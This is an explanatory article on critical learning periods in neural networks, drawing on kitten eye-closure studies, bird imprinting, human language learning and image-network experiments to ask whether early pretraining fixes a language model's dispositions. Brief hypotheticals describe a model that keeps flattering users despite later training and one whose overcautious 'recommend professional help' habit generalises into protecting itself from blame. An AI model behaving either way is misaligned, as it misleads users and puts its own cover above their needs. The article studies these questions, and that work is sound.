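# Critical learning periods in neural networks and the persistence of early-formed dispositions

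## What would it mean for early training to fix what a network becomes?

A critical period is a stretch of early learning when a temporary change in input has lasting effects that the same change would not have later. The idea comes from biology, where the standard example is a kitten that never sees well through an eye that was covered in its first months. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, reported that artificial neural networks similarly stayed worse at recognising objects if their first training images were blurred for too long. A sensitive period is the milder case, after which learning is harder but still possible.

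Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where it concerns behavior more than vision. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and only afterwards is trained to behave as an assistant. Most work on making these models safe has focused on the later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues point out in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that this focus assumes the earlier training produces a capable but fairly neutral starting point. If the earlier training instead sets tendencies that later training can adjust only superficially, developers are starting their safety work too late. Whether this is so depends a good deal on what it means for training to "set" a tendency.

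### How a network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training adjusts these weights, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual example of an image network, whose first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that encodes it. These patterns emerge through training rather than being written by hand.

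Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word (strictly the token, a short chunk of text) that actually came next. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

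w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Image networks often train for a hundred epochs or more, but a language model may train on most of its text about once, so researchers measure its progress in tokens.

The learning rate rarely stays constant during training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes common schedules in which the rate climbs from near zero during a warm-up, may hold steady at a high value, and then decays, with developers often saving their best data for the fast part of the decay. The size of the training steps therefore depends on when the data is used.

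The update rule also gives no guarantee that the order of the data is immaterial. Take one step on data A and then one on data B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, where g_A is the gradient for A. The gradient for B, computed from this new position, differs from what it would have been at the old one by about −ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. Working through both orders, Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the difference between the two final sets of weights as

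η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

to leading order. For one pair of small steps this is tiny, but it is generally not zero, and training takes a great many steps.

Path dependence means that the final network depends on the order of its training, not only on the total data. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an Alignment Forum post, uses the term more widely, for any sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, and infers that early interventions could be potent where path dependence is high. That may be right, but path dependence implies only that order makes a difference, and the last data could equally have more influence. A critical period requires both path dependence and a greater influence from early training.

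### The stages of a language model's training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's final weights. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the resulting model as M_post[M_mid[M_pre[M_rand]]], where M_rand is a network with random weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Midtraining follows, using less data that is more carefully selected, and often resets the learning rate. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant. Post-training gives the model that role, usually through some combination of three methods.

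Fine-tuning on demonstrations continues the prediction of text, but on examples of good answers. In preference training, as described in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to reproduce the rankings as scores, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Preference training normally includes a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, typically the one the stage started with, so it deliberately preserves some of the effects of earlier training. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that achieve something. The reward can be the reward model's score, as in preference training, or it can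 come from an automatic check. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run the model's code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test.

The open model Olmo 3 illustrates the relative size of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 to 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger version, and post-training took about nine. Preference training by reinforcement learning typically uses between 100 million and 10 billion tokens, which is hundreds to tens of thousands of times fewer than Olmo 3's pretraining used.

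The steps also get smaller. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of a smaller model from the same family, the learning rate starts at about 7 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for demonstrations and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for preferences, and is 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning, roughly a 150-fold fall. Post-training may still change the network substantially, because how far the weights move also depends on how many steps there are and whether they pull in the same direction, and a small change in the weights can alter behaviour a great deal.

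The boundaries between training stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between two others. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, which are typical of post-training, in their midtraining data. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains on synthetic documents (machine-written texts meant to instil a fact or tendency) before demonstrations and reinforcement learning. A LessWrong discussion, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, observes that this could count as either midtraining or post-training, since the company releases no base model. When a study finds that a tendency from "pretraining" survived "post-training", it is therefore worth checking how the study separated the two stages.

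### Skills, dispositions and four different claims

A skill is something a system can do, and a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call dispositions propensities, give the distinction a mathematical form. For a skill, the probability of success on a task rises steadily with ability:

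P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition θ is the strength of the tendency, and the formula has two such curves multiplied together (with a factor to keep the peak at 1), one rising at a lower bound and one falling at an upper bound, so that success is likely only in the band between.

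One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10. Both earn less on average than they could, even though both can do the arithmetic. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) later listed 28 such tendencies, including risk aversion, conformity and the need for power.

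Dispositions are also hard to train one at a time. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it wants for its models, warns that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might generalise to protecting itself from blame at the expense of the people it serves.

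"Early training fixes what a network becomes" can thus mean at least four things.

It can mean that early training permanently damages a skill. An image network first trained on blurred pictures might never learn to tell two similar breeds of dog apart. It could still learn an unrelated task as fast as a fresh network, and it has little or nothing that could be called a character.

It can mean that early training leaves an internal trace. Sweeney compared models that had received the same two sources of data in opposite orders, and identified the order from the weights in 92% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Two such models could be equally skilled and equally well behaved. The trace also faded with further training, so it need not be permanent. (In a trivial sense every lasting difference in behaviour has a trace, since the weights must differ somewhere. The claim becomes interesting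 when the trace reveals something that behaviour does not.)

The third meaning is a reduced ability to learn, usually called loss of plasticity. Plasticity is the capacity to change in response to new input. For example, a network might train on French for so long that it needs three times as many examples as a fresh network to learn Finnish, even though its French is excellent and its dispositions are unchanged.

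The last meaning is that early training creates a behavioural tendency that later training cannot reverse. Suppose a model is trained early on many stories about machines that flatter people, and it keeps flattering its users whatever its developers do afterwards. It might still score as well as other models in mathematics and learn new subjects just as quickly.

Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a network's permanent loss of visual ability does not show that a language model could never recover its honesty. The visual loss limits how well the network can perform, while honesty is a preference among things the model can already do. A general loss of plasticity would preserve whatever dispositions the model already had, good or bad.

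### How to test for persistence

The basic experiment compares two networks that had different early training but identical later training. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI systems, then trained all four on the same 2.15 million demonstration conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. They tested the models on scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful course of action and counted the choices. They repeated each question in eight formats because rewording it or reordering the options can change the answer. Such work requires models from the middle of training, which is why open collections of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) matter. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the latest collection, a set of five small models released for research.

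This design can show that an early difference lasts, but to show a critical period it needs a third network that receives the same unusual data late in training. Without that comparison, the experiment can't rule out that the data would have had the same effect at any time. All the networks also need the same amount of ordinary training after the unusual data end, or the late one will look worse merely because it had less time to recover.

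One must also choose what to compare at the end of training. Behaviour is the obvious candidate and usually the one that matters in practice, but internal representations can differ even where behaviour agrees. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) concludes that persistence "depends on what is measured", after tracking how much a model's output changes when one bypasses each of its blocks of layers in turn. Over pretraining, the ranking of the blocks largely held while the size of the responses shifted.

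A third measure is how quickly the network learns in later training. A network that recovers an old behaviour unusually fast had retained some of it, while one that learns a new behaviour unusually slowly has lost plasticity. The last measure is the amount of training needed to remove the difference altogether. This is the closest to what people mean by "fixed", but it also takes the most compute to determine.

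The length of the later training limits what any of these studies can show. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes applying the same reinforcement learning to two versions of a model, one of which had extra midtraining. The version with extra midtraining started about two percentage points ahead on a programming test and kept its lead throughout. But the reinforcement learning lasted 20 steps, in a single run, and the paper claims only that the advantage is not lost when reinforcement learning begins.

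Even a successful experiment can leave room for interpretation. Suppose model A misbehaves in 50% of test scenarios and model B in 10%, because of what they read in pretraining. After identical post-training, A misbehaves in 20% and B still in 10%, so the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10. It is equally fair to say that the effect of pretraining persists, since A still misbehaves twice as often as B, and that post-training removes most of it, since three-quarters of the gap is gone. The size of the remaining effect also depends on the scale. A's odds of misbehaving were nine times B's before post-training and 2.25 times B's after it. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians prefer for odds, about 37% of the difference remains, rather than 25%.

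Chance can also affect the final gap between A and B. With 100 scenarios per model, the standard error of the gap is 5 points, so a gap of 10 points is only just distinguishable from noise. With 4,000 scenarios, the standard error falls below one point. However, using more scenarios doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. Accounting for that variation requires training several copies of A and B from different random starting weights.

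More training would help show whether the effect of A's early training persists. If a second round of the same post-training brought A down to 12%, the effect would be fading slowly, and "persists" would mean only that the developers had stopped early. If A stayed at 20% after many more rounds, the effect would persist in a stronger sense. One could also train both models briefly on a few examples of misbehaviour. If A returned to 50% while B hardly changed, the 10-point gap would have understated how much of A's early training remained.

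## What do critical periods and imprinting look like in animals and people?

### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and wanted to know how much the wiring there depends on seeing. Doctors already knew that children born with cataracts (clouded lenses) often saw poorly even after surgery. In *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) recalls that raising kittens in total darkness was difficult, so he and Hubel instead stitched the lids of one eye shut, which let in light but no shapes, and kept the other eye as a control.

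Kittens that had one eye kept closed for three months were blind in that eye when it was reopened. The eye looked normal, and the problem seemed to be in the cortex. Normally 84% of cells there respond to either eye, according to Mitchell and Maurer (2022) in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that in kittens deprived for at least a month, over 98% of the recorded cells did not respond to the eye that had been closed. Closing an adult cat's eye for three months had no such effect.

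This comparison with an adult rested on a single cat. In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel closed eyes at a range of ages to find when the critical period begins and ends. They concluded that susceptibility begins near the start of the fourth week, stays high until the sixth to eighth week, and disappears around the end of the third month. The end date also rested on one animal, which had spent a long time with both eyes open before the recording and may have partly recovered. Later researchers closed one eye for three months in older cats. They found a shift towards the open eye in six cats deprived from eight or nine months of age, but no significant shift in four deprived from twelve months. Mitchell and Maurer therefore put the end of the critical period at about a year, rather than the generally accepted eight months, and stress that both figures depend on very few animals.

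Wiesel and Hubel reported in 1965 that kittens regained sight in the deprived eye slowly and inadequately, even when forced to use it. When other researchers opened the closed eye and closed the other at five weeks of age, the cortex shifted completely to the newly opened eye, but the same switch at 14 weeks changed nothing. Opening the deprived eye without closing the other achieved much less, and Movshon (1976) describes the recovery of cortical cells as surprisingly small even within the sensitive period. In monkeys, switching eyes had no effect after nine and a half months, although closing an eye at that age still does harm.

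Damage from closing an eye early in life can look largely reversible in tests of behaviour but permanent in recordings from the cortex. Wiesel's group closed one monkey's right eye from day 21 to day 30, then left both eyes open for four years. The monkey at first seemed blind in the right eye but slowly recovered an acuity of 20/80 to 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the left. Most of its cortical cells still did not respond to the right eye, although the monkey had also developed a squint, which may have limited the cells' recovery.

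A single cell can have different critical periods for different properties. Nigel Daw and colleagues closed one eye of each kitten while showing it patterns that moved in one direction, then switched both the closed eye and the direction. Most cells ended up responding mainly to the eye that was open last, but preferred the direction of motion that the kitten had seen first. The critical period for direction had therefore ended before the one for eye preference.

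Some damage appears only later. Infants treated early for a cataract in one eye can reach normal acuity by their first birthday if they wear a patch over the good eye for much of the day. But from about age two they fall behind, because their sight does not keep improving as other children's does. Mitchell and Maurer call this a sleeper effect, and a study that ended at twelve months would have missed it.

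### Competition between the eyes

More than half the cells in kittens with both eyes closed continued to respond to both eyes. Disuse alone would not explain this, since closing both eyes should then have been at least as harmful as closing one. Wiesel and Hubel proposed that the two eyes compete for connections to cortical cells, so that an active eye displaces one without input.

The anatomist Ray Guillery tested whether closing one eye does harm because the two eyes compete. Only one eye sees the outer edge of the visual field, so the brain cells that serve that edge face no competition from the other eye, and closing the eye should do them little harm. Guillery and Dennis Stelzner raised three kittens with one eye closed. In the relay station between eye and cortex, cells shrank only in the region that serves the part of the visual field that both eyes see. The same pattern was already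 visible in Wiesel and Hubel's published photographs.

To test whether the edge of the visual field was special in some other way, Guillery created an artificial one-eyed region in the middle of the field in 1972 by destroying a small patch of retina in the *open* eye. The lesion removed the closed eye's competitor without giving the closed eye any extra vision. The closed eye's cells in the matching region grew to normal size, as Sherman, Mason and colleagues recount in *Ranier (Ray) W. Guillery*. Sherman, Guillery and colleagues (1974) extended the result to behaviour in *Behavioral, electrophysiological and morphological studies of binocular competition*. Their cats turned towards objects that the deprived eye saw in this region or at the naturally one-eyed edge of the visual field, but failed to respond to objects that it saw where the two eyes still competed.

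Competition between the eyes explains only some of the effects of early deprivation. In people, cataracts in one eye harm basic abilities such as acuity more than cataracts in both eyes do, at least when treatment comes late. But cataracts in both eyes do more harm to the ability to judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots. The threshold for this task is about 1.5 times normal after cataracts in one eye and 4.9 times normal after cataracts in both. One possible reason for the greater harm is that other senses take over parts of the visual cortex that receive no input from either eye.

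Mower (1991) and earlier studies found that rearing cats in the dark slows the whole critical period, so that susceptibility to eye closure rises and declines later than usual. Darkness that begins after six to eight weeks of normal vision also delays the decline. Stitching both eyelids shut, which still lets in some light, does not change the timing. The critical period therefore depends on more than age, and activity in the visual pathway seems to speed its progress.

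### Imprinting and its reversal

Imprinting is closer than eyesight to the question of dispositions, because the animal acquires a preference. Newly hatched geese, ducks and chickens follow the first suitable moving object they see, which is normally their mother. In *Der Kumpan in der Umwelt des Vogels* (1935), Konrad Lorenz described goslings that followed him instead. He held that this learning occurs only in a short period early in life, cannot be reversed, and also determines which species the bird will court as an adult. Researchers now distinguish filial imprinting (whom to follow) from sexual imprinting (whom to court).

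Experiments have contradicted the claim that filial imprinting is irreversible. Salzen and Meyer (1968), in *Reversibility of Imprinting*, housed chicks with one coloured object until they preferred it, then housed them with another, which they came to prefer instead. But Cherfas and Scott (1981), in *Impermanent Reversal of Filial Imprinting*, found that the original preference could return after chicks had spent some time away from both objects, so the second preference had not erased the first. A preference for a stuffed hen is also harder to reverse than one for a coloured box.

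Sexual imprinting seemed more durable. In the 1960s and 1970s, Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches. As adults, the males courted Bengalese females. When they had no alternative, many lived and bred with female zebra finches for months or years. Yet they returned to courting Bengalese females when Immelmann gave them a choice between the two.

Later experiments by Immelmann's group and by Kruijt and Meeuwissen (1991), in *Sexual Preferences of Male Zebra Finches*, found that a male's preference could still shift if his first adult experience was with zebra finches. In his earlier experiments, Immelmann had usually tested the males' preferences before housing them with their own species, and the test itself let them court a Bengalese female. On this account, the young bird acquires a preference in the nest and his first courtship consolidates it, so a brief encounter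 with the foster species at that point can protect the early preference against much longer experience afterwards.

### How a window opens, closes and reopens

The visual critical period is usually thought to open because inhibition matures. Fast-firing inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin restrain their neighbours and mature some time after the eyes open. In mice given diazepam, a drug that strengthens inhibition, closing an eye alters the visual cortex at an unusually early age. Researchers have also transplanted immature inhibitory neurons into adult mice. About 34 days later, when the new cells reached the age at which native ones are thought to open the critical period, closing an eye again altered the cortex.

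Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute that a critical period opens at all. They point out that the balance between excitation and inhibition is the same just after the eyes open as during the classic critical period. They think the standard measure, which compares the strength of the two eyes, created the illusion of an opening. In mice, each half of the cortex at first responds almost entirely to the eye on the opposite side. If that eye is closed in the first week, its responses develop fairly normally, but responses to the open eye fail to strengthen. The ratio between the eyes hardly changes, so the experiment appears to show no effect. In their view, the cortex learns continuously from the start, and inhibition consolidates what it has learned. They also explain the transplants differently, arguing that depriving an eye briefly silences the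 new inhibitory cells and that this loss of inhibition allows connections to change.

Several physical changes help close the critical period for vision. Connections that bring visual input into the cortex lose a type of receptor needed to strengthen and weaken them. Meshes of protein and sugar, known as perineuronal nets, form around inhibitory neurons, and proteins in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, restrict new growth. Mitchell and Maurer describe such molecules as brakes.

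Removing a molecular brake on plasticity can restore it. An enzyme that dissolves perineuronal nets made adult rats susceptible to the effects of eye closure again, and removing one receptor for growth-blocking proteins from a single layer of the cortex keeps adult mice as plastic as juveniles. In some animals, darkness alone works. Researchers closed one eye of month-old kittens for a week, waited eight weeks until vision in that eye had stopped improving, and then kept the animals in the dark for ten days. Acuity in the weak eye rose to normal in about a week. The treatment abruptly stops working at about 27 weeks of age and fails in adult cats.

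Other critical periods can also reopen. Young mice learn to prefer a place where they have had company, an ability that fades in adulthood. In *Psychedelics Reopen the Social Reward Learning Critical Period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) found that a single dose of a psychedelic restored this ability in adult mice. The effect lasted about two days with ketamine, two weeks with psilocybin and at least four weeks with ibogaine.

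Results in people are more modest. Seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes played a first-person shooting game for 40 hours over four weeks. Most improved in acuity and in seeing motion, and the gains were still there nine months later, but none of these abilities became normal. Drugs expected to restore plasticity have so far failed to help adults with a weak eye. But some adults who lose the sight of their good eye recover better vision in the weak one, which suggests that connections from the weak eye had survived and the good eye had been suppressing them.

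### Learning within a stable pattern

In *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, Eric Knudsen (2004) gives a general explanation of why the effects of early experience last. A neural circuit begins with several possible patterns of connection, some of which its genes favour. Early experience strengthens one pattern, and may eliminate connections that the others would need, until that pattern is much more stable than the others. Knudsen compares this to a ball on an uneven surface. At first the surface is shallow and a push can send the ball almost anywhere, but experience digs a valley around it. Learning continues later, but it mostly moves the ball within that valley.

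Early experience can leave the brain with more than one stable state to return to. Barn owls locate prey by combining sight and hearing, and Knudsen fitted young owls with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Their brains adjusted the map of sounds to match, then returned to normal after he removed the prisms. Ordinary adult owls could barely make this adjustment. But Knudsen reported in *Capacity for Plasticity in the Adult Owl Auditory System Expanded by Juvenile Experience* (1998) that adults that had made it when young could make it again, even though they had seemed normal in the meantime.

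According to Knudsen, the order of development matters because circuits that handle complex information depend on simpler ones, so an early fault in a simple circuit can limit everything built on it. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that keeping the basic features of vision stable gives later learning a dependable foundation, while other connections in the cortex stay plastic for life. An early-formed pattern can therefore be hard to change even in a brain that still learns well.

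### Language and early care in people

Adults who learn a new language usually do worse in the end than children, but it is hard to tell why. Someone who starts at 20 is older than someone who starts at 5, and by any given age has also had less practice. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, tried to separate these factors with an online grammar quiz that drew about 670,000 native and non-native speakers of English. Their model amounts to

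dg/dt = E · r(t) · (1 − g)

where g is the share of the grammar that a person has mastered, t is age, E reflects the amount of exposure to English and r(t) is the rate of learning at that age. The factor (1 − g) means that progress slows as less remains to be learned. The best fit kept r constant until about 17.4 years, after which it fell steeply. Because mastery takes so long, people had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach a native level before the decline caught up with them.

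Researchers disagree about the age at which the drop occurs. Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, reanalysed the data and found evidence of a steadier decline that differs between types of learner, rather than one turning point for everybody. Chen and Hartshorne (2021) had extended the sample to 1.1 million people and again placed the drop in late adolescence. A larger sample does not show what causes the drop. Many people leave school and start work at 17 or 18, as the original paper acknowledges, and a change in how they spend their days could look like a change in their brains. The study also compares different people at different ages rather than following the same people over time.

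The evidence is stronger for first languages. Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some encounter no language they can fully perceive until they start school. In *Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure*, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared such people with others who had learned spoken English before becoming deaf. Both groups began learning sign language at similar ages, but those who already knew English became much better at it. Early exposure to one language seems to preserve the ability to learn another, even when one is spoken and the other signed.

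The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested the effects of early care by randomly assigning 136 children from Romanian institutions, aged 6 to 31 months, either to foster care or to remain in an institution. Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) reported in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* that, at age four and a half, the foster group had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the institutional group and about 109 for local children who had never lived in an institution. Foster care also improved attachment. At three and a half, about half the foster children were securely attached to their carer, compared with fewer than one in five in the institutional group and about two-thirds of local children.

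Children placed in foster care before about age two generally did better, which many people take as evidence of a sensitive period. But the experiment randomized only which children went to foster care, not the age at which they went. A child placed at 12 months had also spent less time in an institution than one placed at 28 months, so the length of deprivation might explain much of the difference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better care helps, but weaker evidence that it has to begin by a certain age.

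### Does the brain age out of learning, or learn its way out?

There are two broad explanations for why a critical period ends. The maturational explanation is that a biological timetable reduces plasticity regardless of what the animal has learned. The entrenchment explanation is that learning itself ends the period, because a well-practised first language or a strong attachment to one mother makes it harder to form another. Researchers can test these explanations by withholding the experience, since the period should then last longer if learning is what ends it.

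Withholding visual experience can keep a critical period open for longer. Moltz and Stettner (1961) fitted ducklings with hoods that let through light but no shapes, and the birds could imprint at ages when ducklings normally cannot. Cats that Mower reared in the dark also stayed susceptible for longer, but their critical period still closed eventually. Stitching both of a kitten's eyelids shut did not delay the closing, even though it left the kitten almost nothing useful to learn by sight. This is hard to explain if entrenchment, the effect of earlier learning, is all that closes the period. It suggests that raw activity in the visual pathway drives the timing even when there is little to learn from it.

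Yamaguchi and colleagues (2012) found that chicks injected with thyroid hormone could imprint after the usual period had passed (*Thyroid Hormone Determines the Start of the Sensitive Period of Imprinting and Primes Later Learning*).

The evidence for entrenchment in language is mixed. Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*, studied eight people born in Korea whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could no longer recognise Korean, and their brains responded to it like those of French people who had never heard it. Pallier and colleagues inferred that a first language hinders a second mainly while it remains in use, which favours entrenchment. But on a pure entrenchment view, the deaf late learners should have learned sign language best, because they had no first language to interfere with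 it, and they learned it worst.

Biological maturation and experience probably both contribute to critical periods, in proportions that differ from one ability to another. Their effects are hard to separate in animals, which grow older as they gain experience. An artificial network does not mature biologically, so if blurred images early in training permanently harm it, maturation cannot be the reason.

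## Can a brief early deficit permanently harm a neural network?

Achille and colleagues tested this by training a network first on blurred images, to imitate a childhood cataract, and then on sharp ones. They checked whether it ever caught up with a network trained on sharp images from the start.

### A cataract for a network

They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For the first t₀ epochs, they shrank every training image to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail but keeps the rough layout. They then trained on the sharp originals for 160 more epochs, whatever the value of t₀. A network with a long deficit therefore received as many sharp images as a network with none, and had more training in total.

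If the blur ended early, the network recovered. If it lasted beyond about 40 to 60 epochs, the network was still clearly worse after the 160 epochs of sharp images that followed, with up to three times the error of a network trained only on sharp images. Performance declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer, with no abrupt cutoff at 40 to 60 epochs.

The damage is visible in the network's first layer, which applies small filters to each patch of the image. Many of these filters come to detect fine detail when the network trains only on sharp images, but they stay smooth while it trains on blurred ones. When the blur ended too late, the network never developed filters for fine detail.

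Every deficit in this first experiment began at the first epoch, so the effect of its timing can't be separated from the effect of its length. Achille and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which they blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing quickly. Blur that began much later did little or no harm. The definition of a critical period requires this comparison with a late deficit.

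Achille and colleagues (first released in 2017, published in 2019) printed their curves next to similar-looking curves from kittens with one closed eye, though they acknowledge in an appendix that the likeness is loose. The kittens had a second, open eye, whereas the network's only input was entirely blurred. The tests also differed, since kittens' acuity is measured with striped patterns and the network had to name objects. Data from animals with cataracts would have allowed a closer comparison, but there was too little to draw a reliable curve.

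The position of the cut-off also depends on training details unrelated to the images. *epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, a LessWrong post, repeated the blur experiment and found the bend in the curve between epochs 80 and 100. Halving the batch size (the number of images used for each update of the weights) moved the bend to between epochs 120 and 160. It also doubled the number of updates per epoch, so the network remained able to recover for about three times as many updates. Doubling the batch size gave a less clear result.

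### Equal numbers of sharp images, but smaller steps

The main experiment gave every network the same number of sharp images, but not the same opportunity to learn from them. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, and it kept falling while the images were blurred. By epoch 60 it was at 16% of its starting value, and by epoch 100 at 5%. Adding up the learning rates over the 160 sharp epochs gives

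Σ η₀ · 0.97^(t₀+k) = 0.97^t₀ · Σ η₀ · 0.97^k,  for k = 0, …, 159

where η₀ is the starting rate. The sum on the right is what the network without a deficit had. A network blurred for 100 epochs thus had about a twentieth as much total step size with which to repair the damage.

Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. The critical period still appeared, although it unfolded more slowly, so a falling rate can't be the whole explanation. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value. The control therefore shows that a network taking small steps throughout also fails to recover, but not whether a network could recover by taking large steps after the blur ended.

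### Blur, noise, upside-down pictures and wrong labels

Some early deficits caused no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues trained some networks on upside-down images and others on permuted labels, so that a network might learn to call every cat a truck. Both groups quickly returned to normal accuracy after the deficit was corrected, however late the correction came. This is probably because these deficits leave fine detail intact. An upside-down cat still has edges and fur, and *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech networks, also notes that flipping an image preserves its fine-grained spatial statistics. The network can keep most of what it has learned and adjust how it uses that knowledge.

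Training on white noise did less lasting harm than training on blurred images, even though the network learned nothing about real objects from the noise and had to memorise which label went with which meaningless pattern. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images contain enough information for the network to learn from, and that part of what it learns is that the world has no fine structure. They compare training on noise to rearing kittens in the dark, which prolongs the critical period.

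*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) extended the comparison to a standard set of image corruptions. At moderate strength, changes to brightness or colour saturation did no measurable lasting harm. Fog, snow and ordinary blur reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, heavy JPEG compression and a frosted-glass effect reduced it by more than two. The ranking can change with the strength of the corruption. In a comparison with pixelation and Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise did the most damage at moderate strength but the least at high strength.

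The harm was also greater in deeper networks. A critical period appeared in a residual network, which has shortcuts that help the error signal reach its early layers, and in a network trained to read handwritten digits without convolutional filters. It also appeared when training used Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, the critical period was shorter and sharper. Increasing weight decay lengthened it, until the decay was so strong that training no longer worked.

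The experiment with wrong labels bears most directly on dispositions. To label cats as trucks consistently, a network must still tell cats from trucks, so it develops normal visual features and attaches the wrong labels to them. Correcting the labels later was easy. A disposition is a preference among things a model can already do, so it looks more like a wrong label than a missing visual feature. On that reading, the blur experiments give little reason to expect an early disposition to resist later training, and the wrong-label experiment is mild evidence that it would not.

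However, the analogy may fail. The corrected labels contradicted the old ones on every image in the training set, whereas post-training covers only a sample of the situations a language model will encounter. Final accuracy also doesn't measure whether the old labels would return after a few wrong examples, just as some imprinted chicks' first preference returned after time away from both objects. Some dispositions may also depend on features the model lacks. For example, a model that never learned to represent a user's uncertainty could hardly tend to respond to it.

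### Two inputs that have to work together

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) split each CIFAR-10 image down the middle and fed the left and right halves into separate pathways, roughly like two eyes, which merged in later layers of the network. They blurred only the right half for the first epochs, then trained the network on two sharp halves for 180 epochs.

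Accuracy alone would have hidden much of what happened, since the network could name most objects from the good half. So they also measured each unit near the output. They held the right half of the image fixed, swapped in different left halves, and recorded how much the unit's activity varied. They called this V_L, did the same the other way round to get V_R, and computed

(V_L − V_R) / (V_L + V_R)

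A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the left half, −1 that it responds only to the right, and 0 that it responds equally to both. After normal training, most units were near 0. After a long enough deficit, nearly all of them responded only to the half that had been sharp from the start, even though both halves had since been sharp for 180 epochs. Accuracy also fell, but much less. Wiesel's deprived monkey showed a similar mismatch between its eyesight and its cortical cells.

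Kleinman and colleagues then left both halves sharp but took them from different images, and trained the network to identify one or the other, chosen at random. This imitates a squint, in which both eyes work but point at different things. The units split into two groups, one for each half, and stayed split after the halves came from the same image again. Accuracy again fell only modestly, because each half was informative on its own.

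Accuracy fell far more when the task required both inputs. In a third experiment, the network received two frames from a short video and had to classify the action as one of 400, so the change between the frames mattered. Mixing frames from unrelated videos for 20 of the 120 training epochs lowered final accuracy by up to 20% if it happened early. This network was a transformer, the type that underlies language models, so the effect is not limited to convolutional networks.

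The appendix to the 2022 version of *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* reports similar curves for several starting learning rates and for a constant rate of 0.0005. The constant rate is even lower than the one in the original control, so that experiment has the same limitation.

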